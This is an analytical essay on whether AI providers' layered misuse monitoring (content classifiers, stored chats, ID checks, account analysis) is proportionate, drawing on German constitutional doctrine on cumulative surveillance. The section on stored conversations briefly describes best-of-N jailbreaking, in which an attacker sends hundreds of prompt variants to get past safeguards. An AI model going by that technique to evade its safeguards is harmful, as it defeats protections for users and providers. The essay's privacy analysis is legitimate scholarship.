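# Assessing the cumulative privacy burden of AI misuse monitoring

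## What is being monitored, and why the layers are usually judged one at a time

Misuse monitoring is how an AI company checks whether people use its models for things it prohibits, such as fraud, hacking, planning violence or building weapons. The large providers run several systems for this at once. Each system that collects or analyses user data to detect misuse is a monitoring layer, and all the layers that one provider applies to the same users make up its monitoring stack. Companies usually justify each layer separately, and critics usually object to one layer at a time, rather than judging the stack as a whole, which is harder.

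Suppose a chemistry teacher pays for a chatbot account. Over one month she uses it to write worksheets, ask about an antidepressant's side effects, draft a complaint to her landlord and get help with a script that scans her home network for open ports. None of this is misuse, but she can still be subject to four kinds of monitoring.

### The four kinds of layer

A content classifier is a model that scores prompts or answers for prohibited content. It is meant to catch requests that look harmful in themselves, such as a request for working malware. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can run several classifiers at once, each detecting one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services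 for individuals* describes a similar arrangement for ChatGPT, where automated tools check prompts, answers and uploads, and flagged content typically leads to a warning or a block.

Some newer classifiers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word, instead of the text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one on more than a million labelled excerpts from AI agent transcripts. It caught 93.1% of the harmful excerpts in their test, against 72.7% for a second language model that read the text, with the alarm set to go off on at most 5% of benign transcripts. That 5% is a ceiling chosen for the comparison, so it is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate in any live service. Every such threshold produces some false alarms, though, and the teacher's port scanner could plausibly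 trigger one.

Stored conversations are prompts and answers that the provider keeps after the model has replied, so that software or staff can review them for misuse that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Some business customers have had zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them, but consumer accounts like the teacher's are not covered.

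Identity verification ties an account to a real person, usually through a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists its purposes as preventing abuse, enforcing the usage policies and meeting legal obligations. Verification makes it harder for banned users to return under another name, and it lets the provider reserve riskier capabilities for people it has checked. Most users will never see such a request. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that the checks applied to a small number of cases where a user's activity had raised red flags, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* also describes its requests as occasional. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes a related check, in which the company asks for proof of age through an outside firm when it detects signals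 that a user may be under 18.

Account-level analysis means examining the activity of one account, or several linked accounts, over time for patterns of misuse. Anthropic does this partly by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries, which helps it find behaviour that looks like a violation "only in aggregate", such as an automated influence operation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same point about violence, that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations does not. When OpenAI's systems flag an account, trained reviewers look at the conversation, its context and the user's behaviour over time. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts.

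These layers depend on each other. Account-level analysis needs stored records, even if they are only summaries, and an identity check extends suspicion of an account to the person behind it.

### The four steps of the proportionality test

The proportionality test is lawyers' standard method for deciding whether an intrusion on a right is justified. It grew out of German administrative law, and the European courts later adopted it. The UK Supreme Court adopted a four-step version, based on the Canadian approach, in a 2013 case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (Reed, 2026), a lecture by the court's president, sets out the steps. They could be applied, for example, to a public library that wants to put cameras over the desks in its rare maps room.

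1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Stopping the theft of irreplaceable maps probably is.
2. Is the measure rationally connected to the aim? Cameras over the desks can show a reader cutting out a page, so yes.
3. Could a less intrusive measure have done the job without unacceptably compromising the aim? If a bag check at the door would stop nearly as many thefts, the cameras fail here.
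4. Do the effects on people's rights outweigh the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will contribute to it? Suppose the library loses one map in ten years, and the cameras would record what thousands of people read. The cameras could then fail even if nothing milder would work.

The fourth step matters most for monitoring. The reason, which Reed takes from the Canadian chief justice Beverley McLachlin, is that the first three steps all start from the measure's purpose, and only the last takes full account of the harm it does to people. Other versions divide the steps differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU body that advises on privacy in draft laws, describes three parts in its guidelines (EDPS, 2019): appropriateness, necessity and proportionality in the narrow sense.

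Courts developed the test for public authorities, and a chatbot company is not one. An assessor can still use the test as a way of reasoning, whatever legal force it has over private firms.

### Why the test usually meets one measure at a time

Reed's formulation refers throughout to "the measure", in the singular. This is reasonable, because a single measure has a purpose that someone can state and an owner who can defend or change it. Under the EDPS guidelines, a measure must be clear before anyone can work out how intense the interference is, and a whole stack is much harder to describe clearly than one camera.

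Timing also makes people more likely to judge AI companies' monitoring one layer at a time. Anthropic described its classifiers and account summaries in August 2025. News outlets reported its identity checks in April 2026. On 9 June 2026, it began requiring business customers with ZDR to accept data storage if they wanted to use its most capable models, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists two further models designated that November. Each step came with its own explanation, and users were not asked at any of these points to accept or refuse the whole stack.

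The governance is also split up. Anthropic describes its storage rules, identity checks and age checks on separate pages, and different outside firms carry out the identity and age checks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a dedicated team that investigates serious misuse and tries to work out who is behind it, though this team works with the company's wider safeguards group. OpenAI, on the help page for its cybersecurity suite Daybreak, tells customers that vetted access and zero data retention "are separate". The companies do consider the layers together when detecting misuse, and Anthropic writes of operating "across multiple layers", but they justify the layers to users separately.

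Complaints also tend to address one layer at a time. Anthropic's storage rule of June 2026 drew objections from businesses in finance, health care and law, and companies including Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic changed course within three months. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) had presented storage as a point of rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Different people argued separately about the classifiers and identity checks. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter in the security industry describes losing an account after pasting in candidates' résumés to screen them, and blames the classifier. A single report cannot show how often this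 happens, and an outsider cannot tell whether a classifier alone was responsible or whether a pattern across the account played a part.

Researchers have tended to divide the subject in the same way. In *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, an early attempt to classify ways of detecting misuse, Javadi, Norval and colleagues separated checks on content from checks on metadata, temporary records from permanent ones, and analysis of one customer from analysis across many. Their taxonomy is meant to support a "holistic assessment", but only of a single indicator. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) considers a duty to report misuse and a duty to keep records separately, and finds an American precedent for the first in the laws on child abuse material and for the second in the laws on bank records. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, gives some reason to worry about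 where piecemeal scrutiny leads. It argues that privacy law has never been stronger on paper but has done little in practice to slow the growth of surveillance technology.

### The question, in both directions

Four monitoring measures that are acceptable individually could be unacceptable together, a possibility German constitutional judges have had to consider for state surveillance. Suppose each of four layers, running alone, would catch 50 of every 100 cases of misuse, and an assessor would accept each layer's privacy burden if it prevented 20 cases. (These numbers only illustrate the structure, since nobody can really quantify privacy like this.) Each layer passes easily when assessed alone. But the layers largely catch the same people, so if all four together catch 70 cases, they fall short of the 80 needed to justify their combined burden. This calculation simply adds the burdens,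 which understates the total because a stored conversation about antidepressants reveals more once a passport is attached to it.

A careful assessor could avoid the mistake by counting only what each new layer adds to the layers already running. Once the first layer has caught its 50, the other three together catch only 20 more and add a privacy burden of 60, so they cannot all pass. The EDPS guidelines require something close to this when assessing benefits. If measures with a similar purpose already exist, the assessor must examine how effective they are, or the test does not count as duly performed. If every layer passed a test that correctly counted both its added benefit and its added burden, the total benefit of the whole stack would also outweigh its total burden.

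That is a real point in favour of judging layers one at a time, but it also supports judging them together, because the assessor can't measure the added privacy burden without knowing what the new data reveal alongside the old data. A procedure that tests only new layers will also never reassess the older ones, even though a layer that was justified in 2025 may catch almost nothing that a 2026 layer misses.

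A layer that looks excessive on its own may be justified if it makes another unnecessary. Asking a security researcher for a passport before she can use a chatbot, for example, seems heavy-handed. But OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can come from a defender or an attacker, and that restrictions meant for attackers have hindered honest work. Knowing who is asking may make it possible to tell the two apart when the text of the request is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to security professionals who pass its checks.

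It is much less clear that this exchange lightens the total burden. Fewer blocks do not necessarily mean that the provider reads less, and the programme requires data retention, except for organisations with an exemption. A researcher who enrols may have their identity verified and their conversations stored in return for fewer interruptions.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system for zero data retention (ZDR) customers in which automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's under keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity. Judged alone, this system is an extra intrusion, because the earlier checks for ZDR customers looked at each interaction separately. Compared with storage that the provider's staff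 can open, it may well be less intrusive. The right verdict depends on what the new layer replaces, which a test of the layer alone doesn't consider.

A whole-system review is a proportionality test applied to the entire monitoring stack, so that it can pick up both kinds of case.

### Three meanings of "cumulative"

People who call monitoring "cumulative" can mean different things. The simplest meaning is that there are more measures, such as four layers where there used to be two. Layers are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to harm, because two classifiers that read the same message and store nothing may be barely more intrusive than one.

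It can also mean more information per person. The teacher's worksheets, her medication, her quarrel with her landlord and her passport reveal far more about her together than separately. In an essay quoted by the blogger Michelle Thorne, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove describes this threat to privacy as "the slow accretion of a series of relatively minor acts". European case law gives the idea some legal support. EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) lists criteria for a serious interference drawn from the EU's top court, including the ability to draw precise conclusions about people's private lives.

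A cumulative burden can also mean that more people are affected. The same guidance lists the large scale of processing as a separate criterion. Citron and Solove (2022) explain that privacy violations often cause each person only annoyance or anxiety, but these small harms become significant when they are spread over a great many people. American courts often miss them because they look for a harm they can recognise.

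The three can change independently. Anthropic's storage rule of June 2026 extended an existing practice to business users who had not been subject to it. The rule added no new kind of layer and changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept. An identity check on a few hundred penetration testers, by contrast, adds a lot of information about very few people. A single figure for "cumulative burden" would hide this difference.

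EDPS (2020), a short eight-step guide to necessity and proportionality, begins with a factual description of the measure. A review of a stack likewise has to begin with a list of the layers and the data that pass between them. For each layer, the assessor then records how intrusive it is, how many people it reaches and what misuse it catches that the others would miss. The assessor also describes what the layers reveal in combination and estimates how much lawful use they deter. The review needs at least one leaner version of the stack to compare with the present one, because the third step of the test cannot be done without one. The review should end in a written decision that says which layers to keep, change or remove, gives the reasons, and marks which reasons rest on measurement and which on guesswork.

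## The legal argument for judging measures together

German constitutional lawyers have argued for four decades about additive encroachment, the idea that several measures, each lawful alone, can together restrict a right too far. Linzbach (2026), in *Additiver Grundrechtseingriff und informationelle Selbstbestimmung*, traces the idea to Michael Kloepfer, a law professor who proposed it in 1983 in a debate about overregulation. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) first used the term in 2005, when a convicted bomber challenged the methods police had used to catch him.

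### The bomber and the tracking device

The man, Uzun, belonged to the Anti-Imperialist Cell, a tiny group that continued the Red Army Faction's armed campaign after the faction had given it up. During 1995 he and an accomplice placed bombs outside the homes of current and former members of parliament and outside the Peruvian honorary consulate. The BVerfG's judgment of 12 April 2005, *2 BvR 581/01*, describes surveillance that had begun well before the attacks.

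In spring 1993 the domestic intelligence service of North Rhine-Westphalia started filming the entrance to his home. It also tapped the telephone in the house he shared with his mother, opened his post, and later tapped a nearby phone box. Hamburg's service watched the accomplice. In October 1995 federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and the federal police added their own camera, observation teams, further phone taps and two radio beacons hidden in the accomplice's car. Expecting this, the two men never telephoned each other, regularly shook off the officers following them, and used scanners to find the beacons, which they then disabled.

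So in December 1995 the police built a GPS receiver into the car. Once a minute it recorded the date, the time, and the car's speed and position to within 50 metres, and the police downloaded the data every few days. The receiver let investigators reconstruct every journey and stop, whereas a beacon helps only someone who already knows roughly where the car is. It ran until the arrests on 25 February 1996, and its records placed the car near the scene of one bombing and near hiding places in the woods where investigators later found bomb-making material. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced Uzun to 13 years for attempted murder.

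At the trial he objected that the authorities had run these measures at the same time and that no judge had reviewed them as a whole. Before the BVerfG he argued that the combination was so intrusive that it needed its own statute. The Düsseldorf court had already said that combining measures does not change the nature of any single one. Germany's highest criminal court had accepted that individually permissible methods could together violate a person's rights if they produced a comprehensive profile of his personality, but it saw no need to decide when that point is reached.

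### Why he lost

The BVerfG agreed that total surveillance, from which the authorities could compile such a profile, always violates the constitution. It still dismissed the complaint, because the legislature could rely on ordinary procedural safeguards to prevent total surveillance, without a special law on combining surveillance measures.

The measures had overlapped very little. The receiver produced data about Uzun only when he rode in his accomplice's car, the other measures supplemented it mainly at weekends, and only a small part of the operation involved listening to conversations. Oddly, Uzun lost partly because he was good at evading surveillance. A suspect who regularly talked on the phone would have had a stronger argument about the measures' combined effect.

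Ross (2005), in *Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the Regulation of GPS surveillance*, finds a more general reason in German criminal procedure. Each law that permits a covert method allows it only if other methods are inadequate, and the more intrusive the method, the stricter the test. Police may track a car if the case would otherwise be harder to solve, but they may tap a phone only if the investigation would otherwise be hopeless or considerably harder. As police add methods, each new one contributes less and is harder to justify. Applying the same test honestly to AI monitoring means counting only the misuse that a new layer catches and the existing layers miss. Ross credits the court with this reasoning, but in the judgment the justice ministry makes the point most explicitly, and the judges relied more on record-keeping.

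They also noted that tracking can make more intrusive surveillance unnecessary. If police can locate a car, they may not need to record the conversations inside it, including those of passengers who have nothing to do with the case.

### The duties the court imposed

Although Uzun lost, the BVerfG held that additive encroachment carries a danger of its own, especially when the methods are covert, and it set special procedural requirements. The prosecutor who requests or orders a measure must know about every other investigative measure against the same person, both at that time and, if the police act later, when they act. The case file must document all of them. Prosecutors must also use a national register of proceedings, so that two offices do not investigate the same person without knowing about each other.

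The legislature must also watch technical change and correct the law if open-ended terms such as "technical means" start to cover more than they should. It must keep checking whether the existing procedures still prevent uncoordinated surveillance by different authorities.

Ross points out that the ruling leaves much open, because the code of criminal procedure governs investigations that lead to prosecutions, while separate laws govern preventive policing and the intelligence services. The ruling gives the intelligence services a way to obtain prosecutors' data but does not clearly oblige them to tell prosecutors about their own operations. A prosecutor could therefore believe she had a complete list of the measures while two state services were watching the same man, as two had watched Uzun and his accomplice. Linzbach adds that more recent judgments leave it unclear whether the court still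 expects agencies to coordinate.

The duty to know about every measure is the part of the ruling that an AI company could copy most easily, but it also adds to the privacy burden. Someone who must know every measure against a person needs a file that lists them, and such a file is a form of linkage, the joining of records from different layers so that they describe one identifiable person. A provider could avoid most of this linkage by keeping a complete list of its layers, not of the measures against each person, and assembling a record on an individual account only when someone proposes an additional measure against it.

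### Uzun in Strasbourg

Uzun then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the court found that the tracking had interfered with his private life but that the interference was justified. It held that several covert measures by different authorities amount to a deeper intrusion and need a stronger justification. It found that Germany had met this standard because the crimes were extremely serious, the police had turned to GPS only after other methods failed, and the surveillance had not been total.

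The German government had tried to end the case early by arguing that the receiver was in another man's car and showed only where the car was. The judges replied that the police had plainly meant to follow both men, and that officers watching the car had confirmed when Uzun was in it. The receiver's data became a record of Uzun's movements only when combined with the officers' observations. In much the same way, a later passport check can turn the logs of an account under an invented name into a record of what an identified person did.

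The judges also treated location tracking as generally less intrusive than watching or listening, because it reveals less about a person's conduct, opinions and feelings. They declined to apply to it the strict statutory safeguards they require for phone tapping. By that reasoning, a system that reads people's conversations with a chatbot is closer in intrusiveness to phone tapping than to location tracking.

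### One blanket store leaves less room for the next

Uzun was a suspect, whereas most people whose messages a content classifier scans have done nothing to attract attention. The BVerfG's ruling of 2 March 2010 is closer to their situation. It concerned a law, challenged by more than 34,000 people, that made telephone and internet companies store everyone's traffic data for six months. Traffic data show who contacted whom, when, and roughly where a mobile phone was used, but not what anyone said.

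The court struck the law down because its rules on data security, permitted uses, transparency and legal remedies were too weak. It did not rule out blanket storage altogether, partly because the law excluded the content of communications and left the data with many private companies instead of in one state database.

The court then set an overall limit, holding that the state may not record and register citizens' exercise of their freedom in its entirety. It counted this limit as part of Germany's constitutional identity, the core of the constitution that even EU law cannot override. Once one blanket data store exists, there is therefore considerably less room for another, including one introduced by way of the EU. A legislature considering a new store has to take all the existing ones into account. The ruling also set off the debate about a surveillance calculus, a proposal to take stock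 of all state surveillance powers before adding new ones.

This goes well beyond the GPS ruling, in which the court considered the effect of several measures on one man. In 2010 it treated surveillance of the whole population as subject to an overall limit, so a data store that would be lawful on its own may be unlawful if too many others already exist. The court did not say what the limit is or how much six months of traffic data would count towards it.

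Stored chatbot conversations compare badly with traffic data on both features that made blanket storage tolerable. They consist of content, and one provider holds everything a user has typed into its service. But storing them has a narrower reach, because a provider sees only what people bring to it, while the data-retention law covered nearly everyone with a phone.

### The conditions for adding measures up

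Almost any two burdens that a state imposes could be added together, such as a parking fine and a phone tap, so scholars require that conditions be met first. *Additive Grundrechtseingriffe in der Fallbearbeitung* (Buchholz, 2024), a guide for law students, lists four such conditions.

The measures must burden the same rights-holder, on which nearly everyone agrees.

The measures must also overlap in time, based on when they take effect, even if one law is years older than another. A measure that has already ended can still count if its effects continue or if it was especially severe. On this view, a conversation stored in March still burdens the user in October if the provider still has it. A scan of the same conversation by a classifier that kept no record is much harder to count alongside later monitoring.

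The most disputed condition is that the measures must affect the same right. Many authors insist on it because the doctrine could otherwise extend to everything. Buchholz thinks it is enough for the rights to serve the same protective purpose. The German constitution protects the home in one article and telecommunications in another, so under the strict version a judge could not consider a bugged flat and a tapped phone together, even though both invade the same person's privacy. The BVerfG has not followed the strict version. In a 2009 ruling on health insurance, it accepted that minor intrusions into different protected areas can add up to a serious one.

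Finally, the measures must be connected. Several authors require a shared purpose, while Buchholz also accepts a comparable effect. He cites a case in which the BVerfG considered a prison sentence together with detention in a secure treatment facility, because both confine the same person even though they serve different purposes. An AI provider may similarly run a classifier to detect fraud and an age check to protect children. These would be assessed separately if a shared purpose were required, but under Buchholz's reading they belong together if both mainly add to what the provider knows about the same user.

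Once the conditions hold, Buchholz applies the proportionality test to the bundle. A bundle is unsuitable if its measures cancel each other out. It is unnecessary if a milder bundle would work equally well, or if one measure could be removed without loss of effect. He expects that to be rare, because measures usually complement each other. Finally, the assessor weighs the person's total interest in freedom against the total interest in the intrusion, and adding measures increases both. In a case modelled on Uzun's, more surveillance raises the chance of proving the crime but also leaves the suspect with hardly any unobserved space.

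When measures are judged together, their combined benefit counts as well as their combined burden, which supporters of cumulative review sometimes overlook. Judging them together helps the user only if the burden grows faster than the benefit, as it can when several layers mostly catch the same offenders.

If the measures together violate the constitution, the legislature can fix this by abolishing one of them or making them all less intrusive. The BVerfG should therefore declare the total burden incompatible with the constitution and let parliament decide how to reduce it.

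### Burdens on different people

Some scholars would also add up burdens across people, which they call horizontal cumulation. A measure might then be disproportionate because it affects millions of people, even if it affects each of them only slightly. Buchholz leaves these cases out, and scholars disagree about them.

A constitutional right belongs to an individual. If a scan burdens each of a million people only slightly, none of them has suffered an excessive restriction, and it is not obvious who could complain. But Citron and Solove's point about small privacy harms applies here too, since a legal test that looks at one person at a time will always miss a harm that consists in being widespread. German judges take a middle position by treating the number of innocent people affected as one of the things that make a measure severe, as they did in 2010, without calling it additive encroachment.

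Klauck (2024), in *Verfassungsrechtliche Grenzen präventiven und repressiven Staatsschutzes*, concludes that the doctrine helps mainly where one person faces several measures at once, so it cannot by itself hold back the steady growth of state power. He observes that legislatures seldom repeal surveillance powers, even after the original need has passed, and quotes the lawyer Friedhelm Hufen, who compared the slow narrowing of a freedom to a water pipe clogging with limescale. A review of a monitoring stack has to address both the combined burden on one person and the steady growth of monitoring, which it can do by recording the burden on each user separately from the number of users.

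### The case against the doctrine

Judges accept the doctrine of additive encroachment in principle, but Klauck writes that it has so far had no practical effect. He says the BVerfG has worked out only its basic outlines because the outcomes of cases did not depend on it. He sees it playing a larger role for the first time in the court's 2021 ruling on Germany's Covid restrictions, where the judges weighed the restrictions together as well as individually and upheld them.

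This verdict is slightly too harsh. In the 2012 case about prison and secure treatment, the court found that the criminal code could not impose a blanket ban on counting time spent in treatment towards a prison sentence from a different judgment. The combined loss of liberty did matter to the result, although detention is easy to add up because it is measured in days.

Surveillance has no such unit, and the federal prosecutor raised this objection against Uzun in 2005, arguing that "cumulation" was too varied and vague an idea to attach safeguards to. He said that simply listing the measures gave the false impression that the police had used them together to build a profile, when they had switched from one to the next as the suspects evaded them.

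The legal philosopher Robert Alexy's weight formula is the best-known attempt to put weighing into numbers, and it shows how the result of adding up intrusions can depend on the numbers chosen. The formula multiplies the intensity of an interference by the abstract importance of the right and by the certainty of the factual assumptions, then divides the result by the same product for the opposing aim. Alexy grades intensity as light, moderate or serious and gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. Suppose that importance and certainty are equal on both sides, and that four light intrusions serve one serious aim. Each intrusion passes easily alone, at 1 against 4, but together they tie with the aim, at 4 against 4. If the grades are numbered 1, 2 and 3 instead, the same four intrusions outweigh the aim by 4 to 3. Linzbach regards Alexy's formula as the blueprint for additive review and criticises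 it as tautological and arbitrary.

Even a perfect unit for measuring burdens may not produce a limit on their total. Taxes can be added up because they are all measured in money, and in 1995 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) suggested that the total tax on a person's gains should stay near one half. It later abandoned that principle and accepted a combined burden of about 57%.

### Linzbach's objection

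Linzbach's book deserves particular attention because she came to reject the view she started with. When she began her doctoral research in 2020, she was convinced that surveillance law needed an additive test. By the end, she had concluded that she was looking for something that did not exist. She writes that her earlier convictions can be held as a political view but are unsuited to interpreting fundamental rights in a way that is bound by law.

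One of her arguments is that before anyone can add up "surveillance laws", somebody has to decide which laws to count, and that decision already involves a judgment about which of them threaten freedom. The total then looks like a finding of fact when it partly reflects the selection.

Another objection is that more rules do not necessarily mean less freedom. In the 1970s and 1980s, German lawyers complained about a "flood of norms" and cited thousands of pages of statutes as proof that freedom was shrinking. Linzbach replies that they never demonstrated the connection, and that in the same years the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) was enforcing the principle that the state needs a statute before it acts, which protects citizens. Similarly, a new surveillance law may restrict something that the police previously did without any rules.

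Both arguments reflect her view about who should decide. A judge hears a complaint about a single encroachment and examines the reasons for it. How much surveillance a society should have in total is a question of priorities, which she thinks should be left to democratic politics.

### The replies

The fullest recent defence of judging measures together is Benz's *Additive Überwachungsmaßnahmen* (2024). Benz argues that the other measures against a suspect are facts about the case, and that a judge who ignores them misjudges even the single measure in front of her. She may find a GPS tracker acceptable because the suspect still has many places to withdraw to, but that finding is wrong if the authorities are also watching his phone and his front door. Benz's second example is the Covid rules of 2021. A ban on most private meetings, a curfew from ten at night to five in the morning and the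 closure of restaurants and theatres were each severe, but only their combination brought public life to a halt.

Benz keeps the measures separate and lets each one change how much the others weigh, in benefit as well as burden, so judges need not invent a new kind of encroachment with its own total. This greatly weakens the complaint about units. A judge must decide whether a tracker is worse for someone whose phone the police are also tapping, and how much stronger the justification must then be, but she can do so without assigning the tracker a number of points. Courts routinely make comparisons of this kind, for example in sentencing. Some comparisons need no weighing, because if removing one measure would not make a bundle less effective, the bundle fails the test of necessity under any scale. Researchers have also tried to build a scale for surveillance, called the Surveillance Barometer.

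Benz is also sceptical of the safeguard that Ross describes, because a rule that allows a method only when milder ones are inadequate gives no protection once the authorities have met its terms. If a suspect is elusive enough, they can meet those terms for every method in turn. Benz thinks reducing the number of surveillance powers would be more effective.

Linzbach's point about lists applies to the isolated test too, which also needs a list because somebody has to decide what counts as one measure. Dividing monitoring into separate measures is therefore no more neutral than combining them. A provider could describe its monitoring as a single safety system or as a dozen small tools, and the dozen tools would pass more easily if tested one by one.

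Linzbach's argument about judges is harder to answer, because there are real limits on what unelected courts may decide. But the argument is much weaker outside a courtroom. A company's board, a regulator or an outside assessor may make openly evaluative judgments about how much monitoring is too much, and calling the result a political view is no criticism of them. To meet the rest of her objection, the assessor has to give reasons for including or leaving out each layer and must not present the total as a measurement.

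### Does any of this apply to a private company?

The duty to take combined burdens into account does not directly bind OpenAI or Anthropic, because Benz derives it from the clause of the German constitution that binds the legislature, the executive and the courts to fundamental rights. The German debate has mostly concerned surveillance by the state. Pohle (2019), in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt ÜGR*, notes that proposals for an overall account of surveillance treat private surveillance as a problem only where state bodies could use the data or the infrastructure.

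Constitutional rights can still affect private disputes through what lawyers call indirect effect. In 1958 the BVerfG decided the case of Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official who had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of a Nazi propaganda film. The film companies had won an order against Lüth under a general civil-law rule against causing harm contrary to good morals. The BVerfG overturned the order. It held that private parties do not owe each other constitutional rights, but that civil courts must interpret such open-ended rules in the light of those rights, and that the lower court had given too little weight to free speech.

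The BVerfG has applied the same approach to personal data. In 2006 it ruled for a woman whose insurer would not process her disability claim unless she released a wide range of doctors, insurers and other bodies from confidentiality. It found that the civil courts, which had accepted the insurer's terms, had not sufficiently protected her control over her information. In 2019 it went further and said that a private company with dominance like the state's may come to have duties close or even equal to the state's.

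A German user could therefore argue that a provider's terms are unfair because of the combined effect of its monitoring layers. EU data protection law offers another route because it binds companies directly. A firm that processes data on the basis of its own legitimate interests must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned. It is unclear whether a civil court would consider the layers' combined effect in either kind of case.

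### The argument that users can leave

The best reason for treating companies more leniently is that nobody has to use their services. Uzun could not opt out of surveillance by the federal police. A user who dislikes a chatbot's monitoring can choose another service, or run a smaller model on her own computer, where no provider reads what she writes. A company also has less power to punish a user it misjudges, since it can close her account but cannot imprison her.

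The threat of leaving has worked for some customers. Anthropic changed its June 2026 storage rule after business customers objected, but those customers had lawyers, large contracts and the option of switching to a rival supplier that advertised an alternative.

The chemistry teacher has none of these except perhaps the rival. She would first have to find out how the two services differ, which is difficult when each provider describes its layers on separate pages. If the rival runs much the same layers, switching changes little. Closing the account may not immediately erase what the provider has already stored. Because the layers are added one at a time, each may be too small a reason to abandon a service she depends on, even if she would never have signed up for all of them at once. In the insurance case, the BVerfG did not accept that the woman could have gone without cover, since disability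 insurance was too important and its terms were not really negotiable. A chatbot is less essential than disability insurance for most people, though not for someone whose employer requires her to use one.

How much the freedom to leave lowers the burden depends on the market. An assessor can ask whether a comparable service with clearly lighter monitoring exists, whether users can take their work with them, and whether leaving ends the storage of their data.

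### When the state is behind the monitoring

If a law orders the monitoring, however, the doctrine applies in full. In the 2010 case, private telephone and internet companies stored the data, but the BVerfG still treated the storage as an encroachment by the state because the companies were acting as its auxiliaries. The argument that users can leave also largely fails, because every provider under the law has to do the same thing.

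A duty to report is a weaker case than a duty to monitor. US law requires online providers to report child abuse material they discover but not to search for it, and courts have mostly treated searching as the companies' own choice, so users can still look for a provider that searches less. But the duty makes each voluntary search more serious, because a flag that once led to a warning may now lead to the police. If legislators extended reporting to other kinds of misuse, as de Mello Barreto considers, an existing classifier would become more intrusive even if its code stayed the same.

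Informal pressure is the hardest to classify. The US Supreme Court considered a version of it in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about drug tests on railway workers. Some of the federal rules permitted the tests without requiring them, but the court still applied the constitutional limits on searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, had made clear that it preferred testing and wanted to share in the results. A minister who merely criticises a chatbot company in a speech has done nothing comparable, but an agency that asks for a particular kind of monitoring and expects to receive the results has come much closer.

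Most monitoring stacks will probably combine layers that the provider chose with layers that the law requires or officials requested. According to Buchholz, the prevailing view among German scholars is that federal, state and EU measures that burden the same person should be counted together, because it makes no difference to that person who imposed which. By the same reasoning, a provider should count the burden of legally required layers when it decides whether its voluntary layers are still justified, even though it cannot remove the required ones.

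## Listing the layers and following the data through them

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court told prosecutors to keep a file of every measure against a suspect. An AI provider's equivalent is an inventory of its monitoring layers and the data each one takes in, stores and passes on. The company's engineers could compile it from system records. Outsiders have to rely on privacy policies and help pages, which describe what a company may do with data but seldom how often it does so.

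For each layer, the assessor answers six questions.

- What does the layer read? A content classifier reads messages, while an age check may look at the hours when someone logs on.
- Whom does it cover? A classifier may cover every user and an ID check only a few.
- What does it store, for how long, and when does that period begin?
- Who can see the data? The answer may include staff, outside firms and public authorities.
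- What triggers it? Some layers run on every message, and others wait for a signal.
- What does it trigger next?

The answers about triggers show how the layers connect. Escalation occurs when a result in one layer leads to further collection, longer storage or disclosure in another. Two people with the same subscription can have very different privacy burdens because one of them once set off a classifier.

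Each answer needs a source and a date, because companies rewrite these pages. For example, in an earlier version of its page on identity checks, Anthropic wrote that Persona Identities, the outside firm that runs the checks, had to delete the data within retention limits that Anthropic had set. The latest version omits that sentence, and neither version gives the limit in days. In several places where the earlier version named only Persona, Anthropic now refers to "fraud prevention partners".

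Some answers will be missing, and the assessor should record these as "not stated" rather than guess, since an unstated retention period could mean anything from immediate deletion to permanent storage. Upper limits also need care, because a company that says it keeps data for "up to two years" may delete it after a week.

### How long Anthropic keeps a consumer's chats

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers the consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro and Max). When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from her history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days of the deletion. For conversations she doesn't delete, the page gives no fixed period and says only that Anthropic keeps personal data for as long as reasonably necessary.

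Chats that a user doesn't delete can stay on Anthropic's servers for more than a month, even if the user declines to share them for training. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* says that people who decline will "continue with our existing 30-day data retention period", which is easy to mistake for automatic deletion after a month. If the chemistry teacher declines in March and never clears her history, her question about the antidepressant will probably still be on Anthropic's servers in December.

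Businesses that connect their own software to Claude do get automatic deletion. For them, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* explains, the 30 days begin when Anthropic receives or generates the text. An inventory that recorded "30 days" for both groups would make two quite different arrangements look the same. (The 30-day rule that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 for its most capable models, and later replaced, was a separate measure.)

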